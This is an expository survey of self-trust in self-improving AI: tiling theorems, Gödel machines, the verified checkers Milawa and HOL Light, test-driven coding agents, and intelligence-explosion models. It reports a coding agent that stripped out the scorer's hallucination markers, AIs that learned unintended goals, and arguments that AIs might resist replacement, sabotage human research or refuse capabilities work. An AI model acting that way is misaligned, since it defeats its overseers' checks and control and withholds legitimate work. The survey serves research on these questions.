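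Demski and colleagues set aside limits on computation and ask when an agent that maximises expected value would leave its own future choices alone. They say that one agent trusts another, which may be a later version of itself, if it doesn't prefer to modify the other when given the chance. They credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning, although Armstrong didn't use this to prove a tiling result.

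Their agents use updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. Under this theory, an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it knew which situation it would face. Suppose a perfect predictor flips a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. Before the flip, an agent that would pay can expect to gain $45 on average. After heads, paying only loses $10, so an ordinary agent refuses. Before the flip, that agent would therefore want to rewrite itself into one that pays. An updateless agent has no reason to rewrite itself because it already pays after heads.

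Let π(o) be the agent's response to an observation o, and let u be the value of the outcome. The agent's rule is:

π(o) = the action a with the highest E(u | π(o) = a).

The expected value E uses the agent's prior. In Dai's later version, the agent chooses all its responses at once, and Demski and colleagues easily prove that it never strictly prefers to modify itself. But it works out everything it will ever do in one enormous calculation, so it never has to trust a future choice that it can't predict. Their main theorem is about the earlier version, in which the agent chooses each response separately.

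Suppose the agent at the water plant could rewire itself today so that it always opens a certain valve when an alarm sounds. Demski and colleagues prove that it doesn't strictly prefer this to all its other options, given five assumptions:

- Each modification changes the response to one observation and can't trigger further modifications.
- Rewiring is worth exactly as much as pretending to rewire and then responding to the alarm in the same way anyway.
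- The agent expects the response that its calculation selects to be at least as good as the best response it could name.
- The response that looks best for the alarm alone is also best in combination with today's action.
- The agent knows that it will follow its own decision rule, though it may not know which response the rule will select.

The proof compares the rewiring with today's other options.

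1. Rewiring is worth the same as pretending to rewire today and opening the valve when the alarm sounds.
2. This is worth no more than the best combination of an ordinary action today and a response to the alarm.
3. The agent expects to do at least as well if its calculation selects the alarm response from that best combination.
4. That response is the one its decision rule would select for the alarm alone.
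5. The agent already knows that it will follow the rule, so it can expect this result without rewiring anything.
6. Rewiring is therefore worth no more than the best ordinary action today.

The fourth assumption rules out situations in which an agent fails to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent must press a red or green button twice, and can't remember its first choice when it makes the second. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other choice to be red, it presses red, so it may get only $5. An agent in this position would benefit from modifying itself.

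Demski and colleagues consider the third assumption rather strong. They compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. The proof also relies heavily on the agent's ability to reason about its own expectations, and the limits on modifications are severe.

The theorem also has little bearing on increasing capability, because its agent already knows every consequence of its beliefs, so no successor could reason better. It doesn't show that the agent's choices are good either, since an agent with a badly mistaken prior may be just as content to stay as it is. For more realistic agents, Demski and colleagues would like to replace the prior with logical induction. But a logical inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost anything, so commitments based on them would be nearly arbitrary.

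Demski has nevertheless lost interest in the Löbian approach, saying that probabilistic results seem likely to be strong enough and need solutions that look less suspicious. Demski also thinks expected value is a better way to understand agents, and would rather prove safety properties of a whole system than prove every action safe. Demski thinks Löb's theorem may still help explain how agents cooperate.

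### When the agent's predictions are slightly wrong

*Tiling Without Omniscience* (2026) examines what happens if the assumptions hold only approximately. Suppose the agent's estimate of how well it will respond to the alarm may be too low by an amount ε. The proof still works, but the conclusion becomes:

E(u | rewire) ≤ E(u | best ordinary action) + ε.

The error does not grow during the proof, and errors in the fourth and fifth assumptions add to it. For example, if outcomes are worth between 0 and 1 and the three errors are 0.02, 0.01 and 0.005, rewiring can look better than the best ordinary action by at most 0.035.

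The note then proves that the average error approaches zero as the agent learns, under either of two kinds of conditions. One kind restricts how the agent's choices in different situations may depend on one another. The other requires the agent to keep trying every combination of ordinary actions forever, though less and less often. At the water plant, these actions would include emptying the chlorine tank into the drinking water unless the designers had removed that option. The results cover only changes to a single response by an agent that keeps the same reasoning system. The note leaves open what happens when a successor has its own reasoning system, as a more capable successor probably would.

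An average error that approaches zero in the long run isn't enough for an endless chain, because the total error can still grow without limit. If the errors are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the average after a million decisions is about 0.000014, but the total is about 14 and still growing.

### How risks accumulate

The same difficulty applies to the chance that an agent approves a bad successor. Suppose each approval carries a 1% risk, independent of the others, and that nobody can undo the damage. The chance that 100 approvals produce no bad successor is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. After 1,000 approvals it is about 1 in 23,000. With a 0.01% risk per approval, the chance for 100 approvals rises to about 99%, which may be good enough for a short chain. But any fixed risk, however small, makes a bad successor almost certain if the chain continues long enough.

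An endless chain can do better if the risks shrink fast enough. Suppose the nth approval has a risk of 1/(n + 100), so that the first risk is about 1%. The chance that the first N approvals are all good is then 100/(N + 100), which is 50% after 100 approvals, 1% after 9,900, and approaches zero as N grows. If the risk is 1/(n + 100)² instead, the chance that no approval ever goes wrong is 100/101, or about 99%. In general, if the risks are independent and none is 100%, the chance that every approval is good stays above zero exactly when the sum of the risks is finite.

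The total risk depends heavily on whether the approvals can fail independently. Suppose every approval rests on a proof from the same premise about the sensors, and this premise has a 99% chance of being true. Then there is at least a 99% chance that all the approvals are good, however many there are. Hibbard's comparison leaves out this advantage of proof. The premises may be as uncertain as a statistical estimate, but a long chain of proofs doesn't have to add a new risk at every step. If the shared premise is false, though, every approval may be wrong.

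If an agent relies on separate evidence for each successor, it needs more evidence for each one than for the last. Using trials alone, it needs about 30,000 independent trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a successor's risk is below 1 in 10,000. If the nth successor's risk must be below 1/(n + 100)², the agent needs about 3 million such trials for the 900th successor.

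## Self-improving systems that have required proofs or tests

A self-improving system needs a standard for accepting changes to itself. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) proposed a very strict standard, under which the system may rewrite its code only after proving that the rewrite has a higher expected value than leaving the code alone. Later researchers built systems that require proofs of more modest claims, and some recent systems accept changes based on test results.

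### The Gödel machine

A Gödel machine starts with an ordinary problem solver, which could run the water plant by any method its designers chose, and a proof searcher, which looks for improvements to the machine's own code. The searcher's axioms describe the hardware, the starting code, what the designers know about the plant, and a utility function that assigns a value to each situation. The utility function is typically the total expected reward over the machine's remaining lifetime.

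The machine repeats this cycle:

1. The problem solver runs the plant.
2. Meanwhile, the searcher generates programs that would rewrite the machine's code, and tries to prove that running them is worthwhile.
3. It looks for a proof that, at some moment t in the near future, u(run this program at t) > u(carry on unchanged at t), where u is the expected value.
4. If it finds one before t, the machine runs the program at t. The program may rewrite any of the software, including the searcher.
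5. The new code takes over.

Schmidhuber proves that every rewrite the machine accepts is "globally optimal", meaning that making it now is worth more than waiting for the searcher to find another. This is because a machine that carries on unchanged keeps searching, so the right side of the inequality already includes the value of any better rewrite it would find later. For example, if a rewrite would cut the plant's electricity use by 1% but prevent the machine from finding one tomorrow that cuts it by 20%, carrying on is worth more and the inequality is false.

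The theorem assumes that the designers can express their goal as a formula and that the axioms are consistent. But the axioms also need to be true. If they wrongly state that a chlorine sensor never fails, they may still be consistent, and the machine may prove that a harmful rewrite is an improvement.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the machine will find any rewrites. The searcher runs every possible proof-writing program and gives longer programs less time. In a language with two instructions, a program that is 100 instructions long gets about 1/2¹⁰⁰ of the time, so finding a proof this way can take around 10³⁰ times as long as running the right program directly. Schmidhuber expects the machine to remove such delays by improving its searcher, but the machine has to find the first improvement with the original, slow searcher.

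Incompleteness also limits a Gödel machine, and faster hardware can't remove this limit. The machine must ignore every improvement that its axioms can't prove worthwhile, and Schmidhuber notes that in some environments it would never prove any rewrite worthwhile. He thinks this shouldn't worry us, because humans can't do much either when no proof exists. But engineers often adopt a change because it has worked well in trials, and a Gödel machine can do so only if its axioms let it turn trial results into a proof about expected value.

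The Löbian obstacle can also arise when the machine tries to improve its searcher. A faster searcher is valuable mainly because it finds good rewrites sooner. To prove that those rewrites will be good, the machine would have to prove that whenever its axioms prove an inequality of this kind, the inequality is true. By Löb's theorem, it can't do this in general. Schmidhuber suggests that it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of part of the searcher is worthwhile. But the proof would have to rely on some other benefit, such as leaving more time to run the plant.

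In 2006, *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* reported that no practical implementation of the Gödel machine existed yet. Recent systems named after the Gödel machine use tests instead of proofs.

### Milawa's eleven proof checkers

Jared Davis built a chain of verified successors for a more limited purpose, checking mathematical proofs. His theorem prover, Milawa, starts with a simple checker that accepts only proofs written out in full. This makes the checker easy to trust but tedious to use, because proofs of useful theorems become enormous. For example, to get from "A or B" to "B or A", a proof must first state "not A or A" and then combine it with "A or B" by another rule.

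Milawa therefore lets users replace the checker, as Davis and Myreen (2015), in *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, explain. The current checker must first accept a proof of what they call the fidelity claim:

For every proof x that the new checker accepts, there is a proof p of the same formula that the original checker accepts.

Nobody has to write out p. Once the current checker has verified the fidelity claim, Milawa switches to the new checker and uses it to verify the same claim about the next checker.

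The chain has eleven levels, including the original checker. Level 2 adds 26 simple rules, so a proof can go from "A or B" to "B or A" in one step. Later levels add rules about equality, then ways of splitting a problem into cases, then automatic rewriting of formulas. Level 11 can carry out a sequence of proof-finding methods as a single step, which makes it a theorem prover itself.

Davis and Myreen measured the savings on one moderately difficult theorem about Milawa's own code. They had Milawa build and check a proof of it at each level. The table gives the size of each proof in millions of conses, the ordered pairs from which Milawa builds its data.

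| Level | Size (million conses) | Time to build (minutes) | Time to check (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | Failed | – |
| 2 | 8,289 | 104.0 | 524.2 |
| 3 | 4,310 | 48.0 | 88.7 |
| 4 | 1,117 | 38.0 | 46.9 |
| 5 | 1,049 | 36.0 | 52.0 |
| 6 | 426 | 24.7 | 45.6 |
| 7 | 222 | 12.8 | 31.2 |
| 8 | 171 | 11.5 | 23.8 |
| 9 | 129 | 2.8 | 7.3 |
| 10 | 58 | 1.1 | 7.6 |
| 11 | 27 | 0.1 | 2.7 |

At Level 1, building the proof failed after using more than 25 gigabytes of memory. Between Level 2 and Level 11, the proof became about 300 times smaller, and checking time fell from almost nine hours to under three minutes. The savings depend on the theorem, and not every level makes checking faster. Checking this proof took slightly longer at Level 5 than at Level 4, and at Level 10 than at Level 9.

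Milawa's later checkers are more capable than the first, but not logically stronger. According to Kookamara's *Milawa*, the project's website, they "accept only the same formulas" as the first. They can prove more within a given amount of time and memory, but the first checker could prove all of it with unlimited resources.

Milawa avoids the Löbian obstacle because the fidelity claim is about what the original checker accepts, not about what is true. If □A means that the original checker accepts some proof of A, the claim is "if the new checker accepts a proof of A, then □A". Löb's theorem restricts proofs of "if □A, then A", which Milawa never has to prove. Milawa does treat A as a theorem once the new checker accepts a proof of it, but its designers built in that rule, and Milawa doesn't have to prove the rule safe.

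Users could keep adding checkers to Milawa forever, as long as each one proved only what the original could. But if the original logic were unsound, every later checker could share its errors. Milawa also can never accept a checker that proves something new, such as the consistency of Milawa's logic, even if the new statement is true.

Confidence in the original checker has to come from outside Milawa. Davis and Myreen used HOL4, a theorem prover with a stronger logic than Milawa's, to prove that Milawa's logic is sound, that its 1,700-line core program follows the logic, and that a specially written system runs the program correctly on a model of an x86 processor. These results show that Milawa either stops with an error message or prints only true formulas. They also found two minor bugs that careful readers of the code had missed, though neither seemed to allow a proof of a false statement.

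Davis and Myreen acknowledge that HOL4 could have a bug, that the hardware might not match their model, and that one of their definitions might not mean what they intended.

### Proof assistants that verify themselves

HOL4 belongs to a family of proof assistants based on higher-order logic, or HOL. Having such a system verify itself might remove the dependence on outside help. In *Towards self-verification of HOL Light* (2006), Harrison attempted this with HOL Light, where a core of about 400 lines of code creates every theorem.

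By Gödel's second theorem, HOL can't prove its own consistency if it is consistent. Harrison proved two similar results instead:

- HOL with an extra axiom proves that HOL is consistent.
- HOL proves that HOL without its axiom of infinity is consistent.

The first result needs an extra axiom because of how HOL is usually proved consistent, which is by interpreting its statements in a universe of sets. HOL's axiom of infinity requires this universe to contain an infinite set, such as the natural numbers. The universe must also contain the set of all subsets of that set, the set of all subsets of the result, and so on, each larger than the last. HOL can't prove that any one set is big enough to hold them all, so Harrison adds an axiom that provides one. The assumption is modest, since standard set theory proves it.

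Without the axiom of infinity, every set that the interpretation needs can be finite. These sets all fit inside any infinite set, and ordinary HOL already has one. The rest of Harrison's argument is almost the same in both cases.

The Löbian obstacle arose in practice with HOL Light. It could verify a weaker system or, with an extra axiom added, its original self, but not a system as strong as the one doing the verifying.

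The weaker result is still useful, because almost all the known bugs in HOL systems involved renaming variables. Careless substitution can turn "the function that returns y for every x" into "the function that returns x for every x". An error like this leads to a contradiction with or without an axiom of infinity, so proving the weakened system consistent would rule it out.

Harrison considered it unlikely that a bug in HOL Light had let it "prove" its own correctness, and pointed out that Isabelle, a proof assistant with very different internal workings, can check HOL Light's proofs. His model of the core left out the rules for adding definitions, which was a more serious gap. Ramana Kumar and colleagues later included those rules and produced a verified implementation of the core. Their consistency proof also assumes that a suitable universe of sets exists, which HOL can't prove.

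### An operating system that replaces itself

Fallenstein and Kumar built on this work to help verify programs that replace themselves. Their example is an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file. In a simple design, it installs an update only if the update comes with a proof that it protects the file and leaves the replacement mechanism unchanged. The designers then only have to establish once that the proofs the mechanism accepts are reliable. If an update may also change the mechanism, each version needs a reason to trust the proofs that later versions will accept.

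Fallenstein and Kumar's program justifies any finite number of updates using model polymorphism, the technique that assumes large cardinals. Let Safe(t, v) mean that version v, along with any versions it leads to, protects the file through t updates. The system installs v only if it has a proof in HOL that, for every t, Safe(t, v) holds if there are t nested large cardinals. The program shows that if such a proof exists and there are t + 1 such cardinals, then Safe(t, v) is true. The current version has to be safe through one more update than v, so its safety proof can assume one more cardinal.

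They contrasted this approach with Milawa's. Milawa requires that a new checker prove nothing that the old one couldn't. A system with their reflection principle could instead require a proof that the new checker's theorems are true, which would allow the new checker to prove things that the old one couldn't. They left building such a system for future work.

*Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains assessments of the paper that the funder Open Philanthropy requested from one outside expert and two of its own advisers. The outside expert thought the paper's system was the first working one to support arbitrarily many layers of reasoning about proofs within a general-purpose logic, and estimated that only about 20 people had the background to start such a project immediately. But nobody had used the system to verify a self-updating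 program, and it seemed to lack a proof checker that could run inside HOL, which such a program would need.

The two advisers doubted that advanced AI would reason mainly by proving theorems. One rated the work about as promising as other AI safety research, and the other rated it less promising. The second also suggested simpler solutions, such as adding enough reflection axioms for a chain of any chosen finite length, or letting an agent improve separate modules that only have to satisfy weak requirements.

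Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, agreed with the outside expert's overview and reported that practical problems with HOL were slowing the next stage. He wrote that MIRI had tried a modular approach and found it didn't help. He accepted that finite chains would work in a sense, but MIRI wanted to understand why its best models of abstract reasoning fail when applied to themselves. It hoped to encourage others to develop verification tools that could handle systems that change, and didn't intend to build AI systems out of theorem provers.

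Soares also argued that if a heuristic approximates a method that fails, the heuristic will probably fail too. His argument is a reason to study self-reference even if no AI relies on formal proofs, but it doesn't show that heuristic reasoners approximate anything like HOL.

### Changes that carry their own proofs

Amin's interpreter accepts a change to its own rules only with a proof in Lean, which shows how to apply the same idea to programs in general. Some programming languages in the 1980s let programs alter the interpreter that ran them, and a program called Eurisko invented new rules of thumb for inventing rules of thumb. These earlier systems were flexible, but it was very hard to establish what they would do after changing themselves.

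Amin's scheme separates suggesting changes from approving them. A proposer, which can be a person, a search program or a language model, supplies a change and evidence for it. A gate, ideally one small enough to trust, checks the evidence. The evidence can be a proof. In other versions of the scheme, it could be the record of a trial run in a closed environment, but the gate can guarantee less from a trial than from a proof.

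Each change to Amin's interpreter preserves what already worked, so the interpreter still extends the original after any number of changes. As in Milawa, nothing has to decrease from one version to the next. Unlike Milawa's later checkers, which prove no new theorems, the changed interpreter can do something new, such as using a number as a multiplication operator.

The gate still relies on Lean, which, like HOL, can't prove its own consistency. Logicians have proved Lean's logic consistent by assuming standard set theory and infinitely many large cardinals. Amin leaves several theoretical questions open, including how to describe the meaning of a program whose language keeps changing, and which combinations of systems and gates can never work.

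### Coding agents that rely on tests

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and four colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps the Gödel machine's goal of rewriting its own code but replaces the proofs with tests. It starts with a coding agent, which consists of a language model and the software that lets the model read files, edit them and run commands. In each round, it picks an agent from an archive and has that agent modify its own software, leaving the language model unchanged. It then tests the new agent on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code. Weaker agents can stay in the archive too, in case they lead to better ones.

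The first agent solved 20% of the tasks in a subset of SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

These gains are large, but a test can reward the wrong change. In another experiment, the researchers wanted agents to stop inventing the results of commands they hadn't run. One agent improved its score by removing the markers that the scoring program used to detect invented results.

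Tests also can't provide the confidence that a long chain needs. Even if an agent solved all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, we could be 95% confident only that it would fail on fewer than about 0.6% of similar tasks. The result is even less reliable if the agent was chosen from many for its score on those same tasks, because some of its success may be luck.

Wang, Piękos and colleagues found in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* a mismatch between how well an agent performs on coding tests and how much its descendants improve. Suppose one agent solves 40% of the tasks but its descendants never do better, while another solves 35% and has descendants that solve 55%. A method that favours high scores would focus mostly on the first agent and might miss the second agent's better descendants.

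Their system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, therefore rates an agent by the combined test results of its descendants. They show that a machine with access to the true value of this measure for every agent could achieve what the Gödel machine does. The two are connected because Schmidhuber's inequality also covers everything that happens after a rewrite, including later rewrites. In practice, the Huxley-Gödel Machine has to estimate the measure from the descendants it has already tested.

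Wang and colleagues report that their system outperformed earlier methods of this kind on SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot, and took less time. The agent it developed on SWE-bench Verified also beat SWE-agent, a leading agent designed by people, on SWE-bench Lite when both used the same language model, GPT-5-mini. The improvement therefore wasn't limited to the exact test used for selection. But Verified and Lite both come from the original SWE-bench, so this result is weak evidence about other kinds of work.

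The pattern extends beyond these two systems. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers and ranks the signals used to measure improvement, from formal verifiers as the strongest to a model's own evaluation of its work as the weakest. It concludes that researchers have demonstrated stronger self-improvement where the signal is stronger. Almost all the systems improve against a fixed standard, and people still audit the results. Very few change their own standard of success without human review.

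### What AI-written proofs change

Formal verification used to require a lot of expert labour. Davis and Myreen estimate that Milawa and the system that runs it took about four person-years. In 2026, AI systems write machine-checked proofs of new results in research mathematics, so requiring a proof for every change is becoming much more practical. Users don't have to trust the AI that wrote a proof, because a correct checker rejects any invalid proof, whether the flaw is accidental or deliberate.

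An AI that is better at finding proofs still faces the Löbian obstacle, which limits what proofs exist. We also have to decide what to prove. The statement "the chlorine never exceeds the limit" is precise once we have a model of the plant, but a successor could satisfy it by shutting the plant down. Adding "and the town always has enough water" would exclude that successor, but others might meet both conditions and do harm in some way we hadn't considered. An AI searching for a successor that it can prove acceptable may well find one of these.

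Researchers have not agreed on a formal definition of a trustworthy successor. Amin's interpreter and Milawa avoid the problem by using the old version as the standard for the new one. A more capable agent should not be required to agree with its parent, because we want it to act differently wherever the parent would have made a mistake. A formal definition would have to distinguish those improvements from new mistakes, including in situations that neither the parent nor its designers had foreseen.

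## What the theorems imply for an intelligence explosion

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion assumes that a machine can design a better machine, which can design an even better one, and so on. Alexander's theorem seems to contradict this, because it implies that every agent has a higher rank than any child that agent totally endorses. *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* uses the theorem to argue roughly as follows.

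1. A system that designs another system knows the other system's code.
2. A designer that wants its product to be highly intelligent will design it to have no false mathematical beliefs, and so will know that its mathematical beliefs are true.
3. The designer therefore totally endorses the product.
4. By the theorem, the designer has the higher rank. If rank measures intelligence, the product is less intelligent than its designer.
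5. Whatever rank measures, there is no infinite sequence of systems in which each totally endorses the next, so the process must stop.

If rank measures intelligence, Step 4 would rule out even a single improvement. Step 5 doesn't need such a measure, and it allows many generations. Alexander is cautious about both steps, concluding only that an explosion is "not a foregone conclusion" once AI is sufficiently advanced. Alexander also makes an exception for designers who collaborate while keeping parts of the code secret.

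That conclusion is easy to accept because an explosion could fail to happen for many reasons. A stronger conclusion would require the premises to hold for real AI systems.

### Knowing the code and knowing the truth

The first premise can hold for modern AI. Developers train a language model by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights. Nobody fully understands how the weights produce the model's answers, but knowing the code in Alexander's sense doesn't require that understanding. It requires only the ability to write a program that lists everything the model would claim to know, which a developer can do with the weights and the software that runs them.

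The second premise is false for these models. A designer has good reason to want a product without false beliefs, but may not know whether it has built one. Developers train a model rather than writing in its beliefs one by one. Testing it and studying parts of its internal workings can show that it rarely makes mistakes on the kinds of questions they tried, but not that all its beliefs are true. Language models also make mathematical errors. Nobody can know that all of a model's mathematical beliefs are true if some of them are false, so its developer doesn't totally endorse it and the theorem sets no limit on its rank. The same is true when one model trains another.

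AI systems that work with a proof checker can be an exception. Suppose such a system claims to know only what the checker Lean has accepted. Anyone who has the system's code and knows that Lean's logic is sound totally endorses the system, and therefore outranks it. Yet the system may find proofs that mathematicians have sought for decades. Its successor may find them a hundred times faster, and if both would eventually find every proof that Lean accepts, they have the same rank. The theorem applies to this case, but a higher rank doesn't imply greater mathematical ability.

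### Whether rank measures intelligence

Alexander presents rank as one possible measure of intelligence, and suggests that "mathematical-knowledge-level" might be a better name for what it measures. The case for rank starts from the difficulty of naming large ordinals. Getting from ω to ω+1, ω+2 and so on takes only repetition, but reaching ω·2 takes a new idea, and so does reaching ω·ω, ω^ω or ε₀. *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* conjectures that each of these leaps requires strictly more intelligence than the last.

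Alexander compares the ordinals to a ladder. A ladder can't distinguish between agents that can all reach the top or, if it is endless, between agents that can all climb as high as they like. No program can print all the ordinal notations and nothing else, so every agent has a rung on this ladder that it can't reach. Naming ordinals is also closely related to writing a program for a function that grows as fast as possible, which is another test of ingenuity.

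The proof of the theorem shows how an agent can gain rank without any ingenuity. The parent outranks its child by pasting the child's code into a program that prints every notation the child would find. This is like competing to name the biggest number by adding one to whatever the other contestant says. If the child invents new ways of reaching larger ordinals, they all count toward the parent's rank, even if the parent understands none of them. An agent can also gain rank just by trusting its professor.

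A high rank doesn't make an agent useful either. A short program that lists the theorems of ZFC one after another has a much higher rank than one that lists the theorems of PA, if ZFC proves only true statements about which programs are notations. But it would take unimaginably long to reach a theorem useful for running a water plant.

Rank also depends on what an agent would conclude with unlimited time, which no real agent has. A successor with a lower rank than its parent can therefore still search more cleverly, know far more about the world, and prove in a minute what would have taken its parent a century. *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* acknowledges that even among humans, some very intelligent people don't know what ordinals are.

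### An explosion needs only finitely many generations

Even if all the premises held, an explosion wouldn't have to last forever. If each agent in a chain runs twice as fast as the one before, the fortieth successor runs about a trillion times as fast as the first agent. An agent that starts at T+ω in the tower of theories can build a fully verified chain of forty successors, or of any other finite number. Alexander's ranks also allow chains of any finite length, because there are descents of every finite length below ω·ω. The laws of physics would probably stop the agents from getting faster long before the chain ran out of theories.

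The theorem does bear on extreme growth models in which capability becomes infinite on a particular date, called a singularity. Ord (2026) shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that if AI improves in separate generations, infinitely many generations must occur before that date. In one of Ord's examples, from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, computers take two years to double in speed, and the researchers who improve them are programs that run on those computers. The next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, so infinitely many generations fit into four years. An infinite sequence in which each generation totally endorsed the next would contradict Alexander's theorem.

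There is already good reason not to expect such a singularity. Ord proves that it occurs exactly when capability grows without bound and the times taken to produce each generation add up to a finite total. If every generation takes at least a day, only finitely many fit into any finite period, and each adds only a finite amount of capability. Capability can still grow faster than exponentially, but it can't become infinite by any date. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity, so the theorem rules out an outcome that hardly anyone predicts.

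### Information from outside

*Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* applies the theorem to real agents by imagining that their senses are cut off while they list what they know. Alexander allows that some agents might refuse to say anything or angrily demand their senses back.

Real AI systems don't develop in isolation like this. The survey *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes feedback from people, from the results of acting in an environment, and from other AI models. A new model may also learn from mathematics published after its predecessor was trained, which could raise its rank. Experiments at a water plant could make it much better at running the plant, though they would teach it nothing about ordinals.

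Alexander also suggests, based on the theorem, that people who worry about advanced AI getting out of control could limit how many different kinds they create. If they created only one, the theorem would restrict its ability to reproduce. But the restriction would apply only if the AI insisted on knowing its children were truthful. The theorem wouldn't limit how many descendants an AI could have if it didn't check.

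### Limits that don't come from verification

Models that learn from their own output face a different problem, which researchers call model collapse. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) describes it as a gradual loss of diversity over successive generations. Suppose one in every thousand incidents in a plant's records is a cracked valve. A model learns this frequency perfectly and then generates 1,000 incidents to train its successor. There is a 37% chance that none of them involves a cracked valve. The successor would then have no evidence that valves ever crack, and neither would any later model if each learned only from the one before it.

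Model collapse is about what a model learns from, whereas Alexander's theorem is about what an agent knows of its child. Collapse can happen even if no model tries to verify another. It also has a different remedy, which is to add something that corrects the errors, such as the reliable checks that Chen and colleagues associate with stronger self-improvement.

John von Neumann suggested another limit in the 1940s. He thought that machines below a certain level of complexity could build only machines simpler than themselves, while machines above it could build more complex ones, perhaps explosively. He connected this threshold with the ability to reproduce, which requires a machine to have a description of itself. Zhang and colleagues suggest that language models may have to cross a similar threshold before they can keep improving without help. The models would need to simulate and evaluate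 their own operation, and the researchers find no evidence that current models can fully do this.

This hypothesis concerns AI systems that improve themselves without human help. Human engineers build better models even though they can't simulate their own brains. Crossing the threshold also wouldn't remove Alexander's limit, because a truthful agent that knows its own code still can't know that a copy of itself is truthful.

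### Whether AIs would decline to improve themselves

An agent that insists on full verification can choose not to build a successor rather than build a weaker one. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this agent's situation as a harder version of the tiling problem, in which the successor must be more intelligent than the agent and still be trustworthy. People face much the same problem when they build AI. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2024) infers from this similarity that most AIs able to improve themselves would have good reasons not to.

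Salib argues, without using Löb's theorem, that an AI should fear a more capable successor for the same familiar reasons people give for fearing advanced AI. Those reasons are that a highly capable system could have any goal, that almost any goal would give it reasons to protect itself and acquire resources, and that it is hard to make sure it has the goals its designer intended.

An AI and its successor can end up with different goals even if both are trained with the same reward. Suppose a company trains an AI to make paper clips by rewarding it for each one. The AI makes them by bending metal, and it comes to value bending metal for its own sake. The AI then trains a successor with the same reward. The successor discovers that casting is faster and comes to value casting. The company gets more paper clips, but by the first AI's standards the successor is a rival that wastes metal.

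Researchers have seen AI systems learn unintended goals in this way. In one experiment, they rewarded an AI for opening chests, each of which required a key. During training there were always more chests than keys, so it made sense to collect every key. When the researchers put the AI in a world with twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it had no use for.

An AI that changes its own code runs the same risk. In an AI Alignment Forum post, Salib adds that the AI couldn't count on reversing a bad change, because the changed AI would want to keep its new goals.

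Whether an AI would hold back depends on when it gains three abilities: recognising this risk, improving itself, and aligning a successor (giving it the goals the AI wants it to have). Salib expects them to arrive in that order, because most people can understand the risk, only a few can improve on the best AI systems, and nobody has solved alignment. AIs would therefore stop improving themselves at roughly human level until they had solved alignment. If alignment turned out to be easier than self-improvement, AIs wouldn't need to stop, but then people would probably solve it soon too.

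*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?* takes the more common view that AIs will probably improve themselves if they can, because being smarter helps with almost any goal. An AI that weighed this benefit against the risk wouldn't need certainty, and some improvements might carry little risk. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* suggests that AIs could begin with an only slightly more capable successor that they can still trust. Small risks add up over a long chain of successors, but an intelligence explosion might not require a long chain.

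Faster hardware seems safer still, because it doesn't change the AI's code. Salib replies that an AI might have to build a chip factory to get it, which people could notice. Salib also thinks that a mind running much faster might develop different priorities.

Refusing to improve can be risky too. If a developer is about to replace an AI with a model that doesn't share its goals, the AI may prefer to risk building a successor of its own. And if 99 out of 100 AIs refuse to build a successor, the remaining one can still build one. Salib thinks AIs might prevent this by cooperating more easily than people do, for instance by showing one another their code. They might also sabotage human research by corrupting data or adding bugs to programs.

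The biggest weakness in the prediction that progress will pause is that developers choose which AIs to train and run, and they can train a model to do AI research willingly. Salib accepts that people could push AI past human level themselves. Even a pause would only give people time to solve alignment before AIs do. An AI that solved it first could give its successors its own goals, which might differ from ours.

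*AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research* argues that AIs ought to refuse such work until alignment is solved, whether or not they actually will. It acknowledges that an AI might disagree if it expected its successors to share its values.

### What growth models treat as decisive

In the main equations that researchers use to model an intelligence explosion, the outcome usually depends mainly on the returns to research, the supply of computing power and the time each improvement takes. These equations do not include verification.

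Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, consider an explosion that comes from better software alone, with a fixed supply of computers. Their central equation is:

rate of improvement in A = θ × A^φ × F^λ

Here A is the quality of the algorithms and θ is a constant. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects the difficulty of further progress. F is research effort, which combines researchers and computing power. The exponent λ is at most 1, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. Once AI can do the research, better algorithms let the same computers run more AI researchers, so F can grow along with A.

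Whether F keeps growing depends on how well researchers can make up for a lack of computing power. If they can do so by choosing and designing their experiments more carefully, progress explodes when φ + λ is greater than 1. If every idea needs a large experiment, additional researchers have to wait for computers, and progress explodes only when φ alone is greater than 1. With φ = 0.5 and λ = 0.7, for example, progress explodes in the first case but not the second. Whitfill and Wu find it fairly implausible that φ is greater than 1, since progress could then explode even with a constant number of human researchers.

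The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. An elasticity above 1 corresponds to the first case, and one below 1 to the second. Whitfill and Wu estimated it at 2.58, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. When they replaced raw computing power with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, the estimate fell to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

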